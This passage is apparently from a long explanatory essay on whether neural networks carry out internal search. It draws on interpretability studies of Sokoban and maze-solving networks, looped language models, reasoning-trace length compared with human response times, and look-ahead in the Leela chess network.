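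and adds the positions one move beyond it to the list. Exploring a position in this way is called expanding a node. For the estimate, they added up each box's distance to its nearest target. If the four boxes are 2, 3, 1 and 4 squares away, the estimate is 10, and a position reached after 12 moves has a total of 22.

The number of nodes A* expanded had little relation to the number of thinking steps the network needed. A level that makes A* examine many more positions may not take the network any longer to solve, which is a serious problem for the claim that thinking time measures the amount of search.

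This result does not rule out every kind of search. A* expands nodes one at a time, so its node count measures serial work. A wavefront computation would take longer when the route was longer, but not when there were more routes. The network's timing partly fits this pattern, since the levels it solved only after more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions. That relationship was absent in a smaller DRC with one layer and one tick, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

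Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network assigns values to rival plans, which is harder to reconcile with search. A probe reading the whole grid could recover the network's overall estimate of future reward almost perfectly. But this estimate depends mostly on how many steps remain, so the probe could work by counting the squares on the planned route. When they looked for values square by square, they found nothing that resembled separate scores for competing plans. This and the A* result led them to conclude, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search.

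### Plans that grow from both ends

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, reached a more favourable conclusion about planning in another DRC. They counted an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. For each square, their probes predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it.

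Together, the predictions trace routes across the board. Routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and several can grow at once. When Bush and colleagues held the player still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks. In some levels, the network first represented a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. In others, it changed which box would go to which target.

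They also built 200 levels in which the player could take either a short or a long way to the boxes, and edited the network's memory to favour the long way. The network then solved 90% to 99% of these levels by the long way, depending on the layer edited. Edits of similar size in random directions worked in about a third of the levels or fewer. Similar edits to a box's route succeeded 56% to 81% of the time. These results show that the represented plans guide the network's behaviour.

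The evidence that the network evaluates its plans was weaker, because it came mainly from examples. A network could replace a blocked route with a working one by extending arrows wherever there is open floor, without comparing the two routes. To find out whether the network compared routes, researchers had to look at the connections that change the plan.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did this for the DRC from the earlier A* comparison. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square, which makes 96 grids, or *channels*. They found that 59 of these hold parts of a plan. In a "box-right" channel, for example, high activation on a square means that a box there will go right. Erasing the stored contents of these path channels at every step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%.

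The plan develops in four stages, which overlap in time:

1. The encoder activates a few squares next to each box and target.
2. Connections between neighbouring squares extend the activation, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Straight extensions are stronger than turns.
3. Walls produce negative activation. This stops the route from growing and can spread back along it, erasing the last part so that another branch can grow.
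4. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains.

One large level shows the third stage. A route growing back from the target reached a junction, continued straight, turned right and hit a wall. Negative activation spread from the wall back towards the junction, the turn there became active, and the new branch connected with the route coming from the box. When the researchers forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the original route stayed and the network planned to push the box through the wall.

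The researchers tested the fourth stage in a level with two equally good routes. Both routes were active at first, but one soon eliminated the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes remained active. They found the same basic structures in four other networks trained from different random starting points, so the method isn't a quirk of one training run.

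### Does the DRC search?

When the DRC plans a route for a single box, it meets the definition of search, though only in a basic form. It represents competing routes at the same time, and its connections predict where each push would move the box and whether a wall would block it. It then discards routes that fail and keeps one that reaches a target.

The network's comparison of routes is quite crude. In another experiment, the researchers placed two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 moves long and the other 7, with two squares missing from each. Both routes reached the target, but the network kept the longer one because its activation was stronger on arrival. When three squares were missing from the longer route, the shorter one won. The network normally finds short routes because they connect sooner, not because it scores them higher. A wavefront also finds the shortest route because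 it reaches the target along that route first, so the process can still count as a search without a separate score.

Taufeeque and colleagues suggest in their 2025 study that a route's activation also partly serves as its value, since targets strengthen it and obstacles weaken it. This may explain why the earlier attempt to find plan values failed. Someone who thinks a search must compare predicted rewards could still say that the DRC doesn't search, because a longer route loses more points and the activations don't reflect that loss.

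A route for one box is also only part of a solution, because the player has to choose which box goes where and in what order. The changes of target that Bush and colleagues saw hint that the network makes some comparison between these choices, but nobody has found rival plans for a whole puzzle, each with a predicted outcome. The 2025 study doesn't explain how the network switches between boxes, and it notes that moving the player by one square can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

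The DRC uses extra time to improve its plan, but it extends rival routes together. Premise 3 therefore fails, and the original argument's conclusion that the system carries out a *serial* internal search is false for this network. The DRC spends most of its time moving information across the grid. This also explains the mismatch with A*, because adding a side route gives A* more positions to examine but need not delay a process that extends every route at once.

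The 2025 study goes further and calls the network a mesa-optimizer, in Hubinger and colleagues' sense of the term. There is now a reasonable case that the network searches, but a weaker one that it explicitly represents an objective, because the supposed objective is spread across the same activations that hold the plan. Still, training penalized every step, while the network learned to prefer whichever route connects first. This difference between what the activations encode and the training reward is a harmless example of what worried Hubinger and colleagues.

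Two further results show why extra time alone is a poor test for this kind of search. In zigzag levels 16 or more squares wide, the network failed however many thinking steps it received, because its activation faded along the route before the two ends could meet. Strengthening the connections that maintain the memory by a factor of 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25 squares wide, so the network already had the machinery for a search even when more time didn't help. A feedforward network with no memory between moves also represented a plan for the boxes, with an F1 score of 84.5%. It built the plan through its successive layers in a single pass, so it could not use extra thinking steps.

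### Extra steps with nothing to choose

Other networks show the opposite case, in which extra steps help a system that has no rival plans at all. A familiar method for calculating square roots is a simple example. To find the square root of 2, start with a guess x and repeatedly replace it with

(x + 2/x)/2

Starting from 1, the guesses are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142, so three steps give four correct decimal places. Starting from 100, the same accuracy takes nine steps. The method takes longer on some problems and its answer improves with time, but it never compares alternative answers. Each step improves the one current answer, which is called *iterative refinement*.

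Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, found that trained recurrent networks can solve harder problems when given extra iterations. In one task, networks had to report, for every position in a string of ones and zeros, whether the number of ones so far was odd. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the correct output is 1, 1, 0, 1. They trained recurrent networks on strings of 32 digits and then tested them on longer ones. With extra iterations, the networks solved more than 90% of the longer strings, while feedforward networks of similar or greater depth did much worse.

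In the example they examined, the network settled the first digits first and then worked along the string, so its processing was largely serial and its latency would rise with the length of the problem. This network would pass the tests for premises 1 and 2 but fail the test for premise 4, because the task has no options or future outcomes to search.

The improvement was similar on mazes, where the network received a picture and had to colour in the path from start to goal. Networks trained on 9-by-9 mazes with 20 iterations solved about half of a set of 13-by-13 mazes, and five extra iterations raised this to over 70%. This doesn't establish that the network was exploring rival routes, although a maze does have them.

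### Solving a maze by erasing it

A program can solve many mazes without following any route. In *dead-end filling*, it fills in every open square that has only one open neighbour, except the start and goal. This creates new dead ends, which it fills in the next cycle. If the maze has no loops, only the path from start to goal eventually remains.

The program erases parts of the maze, and what remains is the path. It never generates a plan or predicts where a turn will lead. It still takes longer on bigger mazes, and stopping it early leaves the answer unfinished.

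Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, found that a later maze network behaves much like this program. Its output matched that of dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 test mazes. It also failed in the same way. The program leaves loops in place because they have no dead ends, and the network left loops in its answers too. Running the network for more than 30 iterations on mazes with loops made no difference, because it had already finished filling the dead ends and did nothing to remove the loops.

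Knutson and colleagues conclude that the network has learned dead-end filling only approximately. All its training mazes had a start with only one way out. When they allowed several ways out, its accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would still have solved them. Another maze solver, described in *NeuralSolver* (2024), also appears to work inwards from the dead ends in parallel, and its choice of move becomes correct only after the activity near the player has settled.

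Latency could help to identify dead-end filling if researchers varied the length of the longest dead end without changing the length of the solution path. Suppose the path from start to goal is 10 steps long and the longest dead end is 12 squares long. Parallel filling needs 12 cycles, while a wavefront spreading from the goal reaches the start in 10. Extending the dead end to 20 squares raises the filling time to 20 cycles but doesn't affect the wavefront. Adding more short dead ends changes neither time, although it would probably give a serial search more to explore. The early studies varied difficulty by making the maze bigger, which usually lengthens both the path and the dead ends and slows all three methods.

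### Settling on an answer, and losing it

Early maze networks got worse if they ran for too long. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call this *overthinking*. They suspected that small errors built up in the network's memory until it no longer held the original problem, so they gave the network the problem again at every iteration. They also trained it to improve partial solutions from a random stage, so that it couldn't learn a routine tied to a particular iteration.

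With both changes, networks trained on 9-by-9 mazes solved 97% of 59-by-59 mazes. They also solved 74% of 201-by-201 mazes, and most of the failures had a single wrong pixel. Solving an 801-by-801 maze took 20,000 iterations. Bansal and colleagues didn't have to stop these networks at a particular iteration, because extra iterations no longer spoiled the answer.

They then tested whether the network was working through a fixed sequence or continually correcting itself. After 50 iterations on one maze, they replaced the network's memory with its memory from a different maze. The network recovered and solved the original maze. It also recovered after they erased its memory completely. Recovery alone doesn't rule out a serial search, which could start again after losing its list of explored routes. But the changes from one iteration to the next shrank steadily, as we'd expect if the network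 were repeatedly refining its memory towards a solution.

Overthinking also doesn't establish whether a network searches or refines. It shows that the network can't preserve its answer over many iterations, but a network could lose an answer found by search as easily as one found by refinement. Losing information about the problem doesn't explain every decline either, since the DRC receives the encoded puzzle at every update and still does slightly worse beyond 16 thinking steps. Perhaps long periods of standing still put its memory into states that rarely occurred in training.

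A network's internal activity may keep changing even after it has settled on the right answer. Knutson and colleagues ran the improved maze network for more than 3,000 iterations and found that its memory sometimes alternated between two states, or between two loops of states, while its output stayed correct. Someone who recorded only the activity might think the network was still comparing two options. The same mistake is possible with the rat's alternating theta sweeps.

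### Language models that loop

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same idea to language models. Most reasoning models use extra time to write more intermediate text. A *recurrent-depth* model instead passes its internal state through the same block of layers several times before it produces each piece of text. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues trained such a model with 3.5 billion parameters in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). Its scores on reasoning benchmarks rose with more iterations, sometimes dramatically, until it was using as much computation as a model with 50 billion parameters. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) converts ordinary trained models into looping ones, so they don't have to be trained from scratch.

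These results support premise 2, because the added loops improve the answers, but they do not show what the loops compute. A model might use them to compare several solutions, to carry out a chain of necessary steps (as the network that processed strings of digits did), or to gradually correct a single answer. Benchmark scores could rise in all three cases. The gains are also unreliable in current looped models, according to *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026), which looks for the cause in how the models' internal states change from loop to loop.

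Their latency is often uninformative for a simpler reason. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that each loop is another full pass through the shared block, so the time per piece of text grows with the number of loops. If the operator sets that number at 10 for every question, the model spends the same time per piece on easy and hard questions, so that time doesn't indicate how hard a question is.

Latency can vary with the problem if the model has a rule for stopping. *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (2025) describes designs that learn when to halt and others that stop once their predictions become stable or confident. With the second kind of rule, a long delay means that the prediction took a long time to settle. The delay might come from two rival solutions, but it might also come from a long calculation or a poor starting point, as in the square-root example. A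 rule that stops the model only when its internal state stops changing would never halt the maze network whose memory alternated between two states, even though that network had already solved the maze.

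## Reasoning length in language models as a measure of thinking time

Most reasoning models write out their intermediate steps, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. These traces tend to be longer for problems that take people longer to solve, so some researchers treat trace length as a model's response time.

### Counting tokens instead of seconds

A language model handles text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. To write each token, it runs the text so far through its layers, picks a likely next token and adds it to the text. Each reasoning token therefore requires one more pass through the network and becomes part of the input for the next pass. A token is like one of the Sokoban network's thinking steps, except that a thinking step leaves the input unchanged.

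Writing lets a model carry out longer chains of steps that depend on each other. In a model with 60 layers, a result can go through at most 60 updates in a single pass. If the model writes the result down, the next pass can take it in at the bottom layer, so the longest possible chain after 1,000 tokens has about 60,000 updates. But each written token carries forward at most about 17 bits if the model chooses it from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (log₂(100,000) ≈ 17).

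Token count differs from both clock time and the amount of computation. A model that writes 1,000 tokens in 20 seconds would take five seconds on chips four times as fast, while doing the same computation. A model ten times the size does roughly ten times as much computation per token, and a recurrent-depth model can do more computation without writing more tokens. Token counts are therefore useful for comparing how one model handles different problems, but poor for comparing models.

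A model that writes a long trace could still weigh several options in parallel during each forward pass. It has to write one token after another, just as a rat has to turn its head one way and then the other, so a long trace doesn't show that the model considers its options one at a time.

### People and models slow down on the same problems

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, gave the same problems to people and to DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The problems came from seven tasks: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive judgements about everyday situations, and puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. According to MIT, where the researchers work, arithmetic took people the least time and the model the fewest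 tokens, while the grid puzzles took the most time and tokens. The researchers counted tokens because the model's running time depends more on the hardware than on the amount of reasoning.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the main correlations from that study. Within a task, trace length correlated with human response time at 0.57 on average, which accounts for about a third of the variation. Across the averages for the seven tasks, the correlation was 0.97. This higher figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on only seven points and the tasks differ in more than the reasoning they require. For example, a coloured grid takes people longer to read than a sum, and a language model may lengthen its trace by copying out the grid.

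An experiment on content moderation shows how much averaging can strengthen a correlation. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) asked 1,854 people and six reasoning models which of two invented social media posts was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. For individual decisions, the time people took and the length of the models' reasoning traces correlated at 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson grouped the pairs of posts by the kinds of offensive language they contained and averaged within each group, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93.

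Both results can be true of the same data. Suppose the difficulty of a pair accounts for 10% of the variation in people's times and 30% of the variation in trace length. Even if people and models agree perfectly about which pairs are hard, individual decisions will correlate at only √(0.1 × 0.3), or about 0.17. Each of Davidson's averages covered almost a thousand decisions, which removes most of the unrelated variation and brings the correlation close to 1. A high correlation between averages can show that people and models find the same pairs hard, but it is little help in predicting how long a model will take on any one problem.

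Davidson also set the difficulty in advance by choosing whether the two posts were equally offensive. When both contained the same slur, people took about 31% longer and the models wrote 51% to 306% more. The task has no correct answer that training could have rewarded, so the models probably hadn't memorized how much to write for each problem. They may still have learned to write more about close comparisons in general.

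These results don't require a search either. When the slurs matched, summaries of one model's traces more often mentioned secondary details such as replies and likes. The model seems to have written about more features of the posts, but premise 4 requires courses of action with predicted outcomes.

### New kinds of problem

Long problems take longer to read, which can create a correlation between human response time and model reasoning length without any shared difficulty in reasoning. In each of the 160 problems in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026), people read about two events and chose the better of two explanations for what happened in between. Problem length correlated with human response time at 0.67, so it accounted for about 45% of the variation in response time.

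After Arthur removed the effect of length, the traces of seven reasoning models still correlated with human times, at 0.23 to 0.55. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, reached 0.20 when prompted to think step by step. Its correlation was not reliably lower than DeepSeek-R1's, so the match may not depend on reasoning models' special training.

Arthur argues that these problems are a good test of search because nothing in their form reveals which are hard. But a model could notice, without searching, that the two explanations are about equally plausible and write more for that reason, much as people slow down when choosing between two snacks they like equally.

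The match largely disappeared in a task that depends on intuitions about how words sound. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) used data from Italian speakers who judged which of two options was closer in meaning to a target. Either the target or the options were invented words. The study compared the speakers' response times with traces from two reasoning models, across two experiments and two prompts. Only one of the eight correlations was reliable, at 0.28. Eight independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time.

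Each correlation used only 50 items, so the study would usually miss a true correlation as weak as 0.2. It is still good evidence that, on at least some tasks, trace length does not strongly track human difficulty. People may find an invented word easy or hard because of how it sounds, while the models receive it as a few arbitrary fragments of text.

### Making the traces longer or shorter

A correlation can't show whether the model needs its trace. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, tested this by changing the length of the traces that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote for six of the original tasks. In one condition they removed the trace altogether. Accuracy barely changed in five of the six tasks.

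On those five tasks, the model resembles McDermott's lookup table with a timer. Its latency rises with difficulty, but its answers are about as good without the delay, so premise 2 appears to be false. The model may still have done useful computation, solving the easier problems within the passes that produced its answer, but then the length of its trace would not measure the work it needed to do.

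Vankov and colleagues also argue that if the match with humans were genuine, longer traces should have improved accuracy. This argument is less convincing, because a person who has already finished a sum does not become more accurate by thinking for another minute.

Hu and Wang repeated the comparison with gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, at low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. The match with human times stayed almost exactly the same. They conclude that training fixes how a model divides its effort between problems, and that the setting only limits the total. However, the setting hardly changed the length of the traces, particularly in arithmetic, where the models wrote about as much at high effort as at low. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen to the match if the length did change.

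Vankov and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b wrote about as much for two-digit sums as for one-digit sums, in a sample of 12 problems. Hu and Wang later compared harder and easier versions of problems in several ways, such as adding three numbers instead of two. The models wrote more tokens for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Many of these repeated the same comparison at different effort settings, so the 48 results are not independent, but they make it unlikely that the models write a standard amount for every sum.

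Newer models do benefit from thinking time on harder problems. In *GIM* (August 2026), Patel, Rezende and McClain varied the thinking level of 11 models on 820 new problems that require combining several kinds of reasoning. Several model families improved by 0.6 to 0.9 units between their lowest and highest levels, on an ability scale where one unit can raise the expected score on a problem from 50% to about 73%. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, gained about one unit when thinking was switched on. Further tokens brought smaller and smaller gains.

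Premise 2 therefore holds for current models on problems like these. It probably fails on easier problems because the models can solve them without the extra passes.

### Long traces that end in failure

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found that people who fail a problem tend to stop sooner than people who solve it, while models that fail tend to write more than models that succeed. On the grid puzzles, successful human attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle. For models, failed traces were about 26% longer than successful ones.

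People who failed quickly often made few changes to the grid, which suggests that some gave up early. The models' failed traces contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", even when Wang compared traces of similar length. In a relational reasoning task, failed traces instead contained more repetition. A long trace may therefore mean that a model is stuck.

Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so Wang had to compare models that solved a puzzle with models that failed it, after adjusting for how much each model usually writes. The pattern was also less clear in the relational task, where successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately. The four models with the most data failed about 80% to 95% of their grid puzzles, so newer models may behave differently.

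Wang proposes assigning token limits at random to repeated attempts by the same model at the same problem. If accuracy kept rising with the limit, long failed traces could still reflect a useful strategy. The extra text would be waste if accuracy levelled off while the traces kept growing.

### Text that does no work

Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* used probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity, and found that models often continue writing after the answer is settled. Stopping them at that point saved up to 68% of the tokens with very little loss of accuracy. With the largest saving, the full trace was about three times as long as the part that affected the answer.

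Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a similar result from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley. Between 30% and 60% of the steps in several open models' reasoning traces had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Removing a step could have no effect simply because another step repeated it, but accuracy also barely fell when the researchers removed half the steps.

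The content of a reasoning trace may not matter much even when its length does. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues found that strings of dots could replace written reasoning on some tasks. This is surprising because the dots contain no information about the problem.

The likely explanation is that each dot gives the model another place to compute. The layers can process a different part of the problem at each dot, and the model can combine the results when it answers. But the model can't write an intermediate result into a dot and read it back at the bottom layer. A thousand dots therefore provide much more parallel computation, but the longest chain of updates in a 60-layer model still has about 60 steps.

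If a model performs better when it writes filler dots, its longer token count is evidence against serial processing, even though it writes the dots one by one. An experimenter could separate the benefit of extra tokens from the benefit of their content by comparing dots with ordinary text of the same length. Any advantage of the text must come from its content, including intermediate results that the model uses later.

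Written reasoning can also make answers worse. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* tested models on six kinds of task in which deliberation harms human performance, and found that written reasoning harmed the models' performance in three of them. *Decomposing Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work on overthinking, in which a language model abandons a good answer after further reasoning or builds on an early mistake.

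### Looking for a search in the text

A reader can sometimes distinguish search from checking or repetition by reading a model's reasoning trace, but not by counting its tokens. The game Countdown is a useful example because its search tree is known. Suppose a model must combine 2, 3, 5 and 8 to make 34, using each number once. If each step can add two numbers, multiply them, or subtract the smaller from the larger, there are 18 possible first steps, 9 second steps and 3 third steps, or 486 sequences in all.

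One model might write that 8 × 5 = 40, 40 − 3 = 37 and 37 − 2 = 35, which misses the target of 34. It then returns to 40, calculates 3 × 2 = 6, and finishes with 40 − 6 = 34. This trace contains two complete attempts, one rejection and one return to an earlier position. Another model might find 40, 6 and 34 immediately and then check all three calculations. Its trace contains no search, even though it has six calculations instead of five.

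Researchers could count the alternatives that a model proposes, abandons and returns to, then see whether those counts rise with the size of the search tree. They should also edit the reasoning trace by deleting a failed attempt. If the model then tries it again, it was using the text to keep track of where it had searched. If nothing changes, the written search may not have affected the model's answer.

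According to the Milwaukee Independent, Apple researchers found that models solving simple puzzles sometimes reached the right solution early, dropped it and went on to wrong ones. On moderately hard puzzles, the models found the right solution only after several wrong ones, and on the hardest puzzles they never found it. The pattern on moderately hard puzzles looks most like a search, since the model produces candidates and rejects them until one works. On the simple puzzles, the extra reasoning came after the model had already found the solution.

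The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* describes a larger analysis of more than 170,000 traces. On ambiguous problems, models mostly worked forward one step at a time, but successful solutions more often worked backwards from the goal or restated the problem in a new way. Working forward can produce a very long trace with only one candidate in it, much as people took longer when they mentally followed a loop of objects to its end.

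A model's written reasoning may also differ from its computation. Quanta Magazine reports an experiment from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University in which replacing correct reasoning traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones didn't harm performance on a formal reasoning task. Written alternatives are therefore weaker evidence of search than the competing routes inside the Sokoban network, which researchers could observe and edit.

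Outside researchers can't examine the strongest models in this way, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw traces. In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, but the company released only a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning. A summary might mention which ideas failed, but it wouldn't show how often the model tried them.

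### Less reasoning on the hardest puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a study from Apple, became controversial for finding that models wrote longer reasoning traces as puzzles got harder, but only up to a point. On the hardest puzzles, the traces became shorter and accuracy collapsed. If the models had been searching until they found a solution, their traces should have kept getting longer.

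One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks take 1,023 moves and 15 take 32,767. If a model uses ten tokens to write each move, the 15-disk solution alone takes about 330,000 tokens. Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* (2025) objected that the models could not write enough tokens to give such answers, so their failure didn't show that they couldn't reason.

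This is a good reply for the Tower of Hanoi, and it reveals another problem with using token counts to measure search. A simple rule gives every move in the puzzle, so a solver doesn't have to compare alternatives, but the trace would still roughly double in length with each extra disk because the answer does. The reply is less useful for puzzles with shorter solutions.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the failures came from a quirk in how companies trained the older models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He added that it would be interesting to rerun the tests. Kambhampati thinks that newer models can follow more steps before they fail, but that the improvement is uneven. The unit distance proof shows that the collapse on these puzzles was not a general limit on what reasoning models can do.

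### How training can create the correlation

A model may write less on very hard problems because training has taught it that more writing isn't worth the cost. Suppose that training rewards a correct answer with one point and subtracts a small penalty, λ, for each token. Suppose also that a trace of n tokens gives the model a probability of success of

p(n) = 1 − e^(−n/τ)

where a larger τ means a harder problem. The model then earns the most reward, on average, with a trace of

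n = τ × ln(1/(λτ))

tokens, or with no trace at all if τ is 1/λ or more. With a penalty of 0.0001 points per token, the best lengths are:

| Difficulty (τ) | Best trace length | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,498 | 95% |
| 2,000 | 3,219 | 80% |
| 4,000 | 3,665 | 60% |
| 8,000 | 1,785 | 20% |
| 12,000 | 0 | 0% |

Length rises with difficulty, levels off and then falls, much as it did in Apple's puzzles. These invented figures show that a sensible stopping rule could produce Apple's result, though they don't prove that a length penalty caused it. Short traces are also ambiguous in this example, because the model writes about as much for a problem it nearly always solves as for one it usually fails.

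The formula predicts the same changes in length whether the tokens are used to compare plans, add numbers or check a proof. People who stop thinking when it no longer seems worthwhile should show a similar pattern, so training with a length penalty could make models' reasoning lengths match human response times even if models and people solve problems quite differently.

Other training rules would change the correlation. If the penalty were zero, the best policy would be to write up to the limit on every problem, because more tokens would always help a little. Length would then carry no information about difficulty. If training rewarded length itself, models would add text that didn't improve their answers.

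Models can also learn the correlation by imitation. Vankov and colleagues point out that training examples often pair harder problems with longer demonstrations, so a model could learn to write more about problems that look hard. However, imitation doesn't seem to reproduce the match with human times very well. Hu and Wang describe a study in which models trained to imitate the traces of reasoning models matched human times at only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated.

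Badly chosen training examples might even make a model reason longer about easier problems. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reports that DeepSeek-R1 used far more tokens to square a number than to add numbers and square the sum. Donders's subtraction method would therefore give the addition a negative duration. The researchers who found this attribute it to training examples that people assembled without any rule for how long the reasoning should be.

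*Performative Thinking?* studies small language models trained from scratch, so the researchers know exactly which traces the models learned from. Its subtitle calls the correlation between trace length and problem complexity "brittle". Anyone who uses trace length as evidence of search should therefore first check that it still increases with difficulty on problems unlike those in training, and then that shortening the trace makes the answers worse.

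## Search and look-ahead that leave no visible delay

McDermott's lookup table with a timer takes longer on hard problems although it never searches, so inferring search from its delays would be a mistake. It is also a mistake to assume that a system has not searched because it answers quickly or takes the same time on every problem.

A program could search decision trees exhaustively, examining one position every 50 milliseconds, but always answer exactly seven seconds after it receives the problem. It would finish a tree of 30 positions in 1.5 seconds and a tree of 126 in 6.3, then wait. On a tree of 1,092 positions, it would examine only 140 before time ran out, then pick the best option it had found. This program examines candidates one at a time and compares their outcomes, but its latency is the same on every tree, so Premise 1 is false of it. Townsend's argument for interpreting flat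 response times as parallel processing doesn't apply, because the program doesn't answer as soon as it finishes.

An experimenter could detect search in a program that always answers at a fixed deadline by looking at its mistakes. With a deadline of seven seconds, the program fails only on large trees. If the experimenter cut the deadline to three seconds, it could examine only 60 positions and would start to fail on a tree of 126 positions as well. A program that had memorized the answers would do equally well at both deadlines.

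### Looking ahead in a single pass

A feedforward network has a similar time limit. It passes every input through the same number of layers, so it takes as long on a chess position with one legal move as on a position with forty.

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero contains such a network. The full engine searches by trying out lines of play, but the network can choose a move by itself after a single pass through its 15 layers. It has a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess when it plays this way.

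Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether the network, Leela, uses its own future moves to choose its next one. They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning first move. They discarded those that Leela got wrong and those that a weaker version of it could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough for the latter. This left about 22,500. One of them takes three moves, counting each side's moves separately: White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

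The network stores a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues ran it on a slightly altered board, where a small change made a different move look best. They then copied the numbers for one square from that run into a run on the original board. This technique is called *activation patching*. If the copied numbers spoil the network's answer, the original numbers held something it needed. They measured the damage as a drop in the log odds of the correct move,

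log odds = ln(p/(1 − p))

where p is the probability that the network gives to the move.

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers patched the most damaging other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move. That lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

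They also found a route by which this information reaches the first move. The network's *attention heads* pass information between squares, and one head in layer 12 often passes it from the square of the third move to the square of the first. The head has 4,096 connection strengths, one for each ordered pair of squares. Setting only the one that links these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and generally did more damage than setting the other 4,095 to zero. A simple probe could also predict the third move from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy.

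The network therefore represents a future move and uses it to choose its current move, without taking any longer than usual. This is strong evidence that look-ahead need not produce a delay, though only for certain positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

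### One line of play or several

Looking ahead along one line of moves does not amount to a search. A chess player who recognizes a familiar trick might recall "knight, pawn, rook" as a single sequence without considering any others.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for rival lines in 609 puzzles. When Cruz disrupted the squares that mattered to one line, the network often switched to the other. This would happen if the network were considering both lines, but also if it had a separate rule of thumb for each line and the disruption disabled one of them.

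Cruz also found that the squares of the fifth move affected the network's choice in most kinds of five-move puzzle, but the opponent's replies had no clear direct effect when they landed on squares not shared with other moves. This is odd for a search, since a chess player has to predict what the opponent will do. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may have been too obvious to matter.

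Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a more serious gap between looking ahead and choosing. They connected each layer of Leela's network directly to the part that selects a move, to see what move the network would play if it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, which they call *forgotten puzzles*, an intermediate layer gave the correct move but the final output did not. About 87% of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

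The look-ahead still worked on the forgotten puzzles. The square of the third move had an outsized effect, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity near the end of the pass so that it gave less weight to limiting the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They conclude that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution.

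Leela also has an output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose, so a search one move deep that compared the two estimates would have preferred the correct move in those puzzles. Either the single pass doesn't make this comparison, or the preference for safety outweighs it. However, such a search would use more computation than the network had when it chose its move, because estimating the value of each new position takes another full pass.

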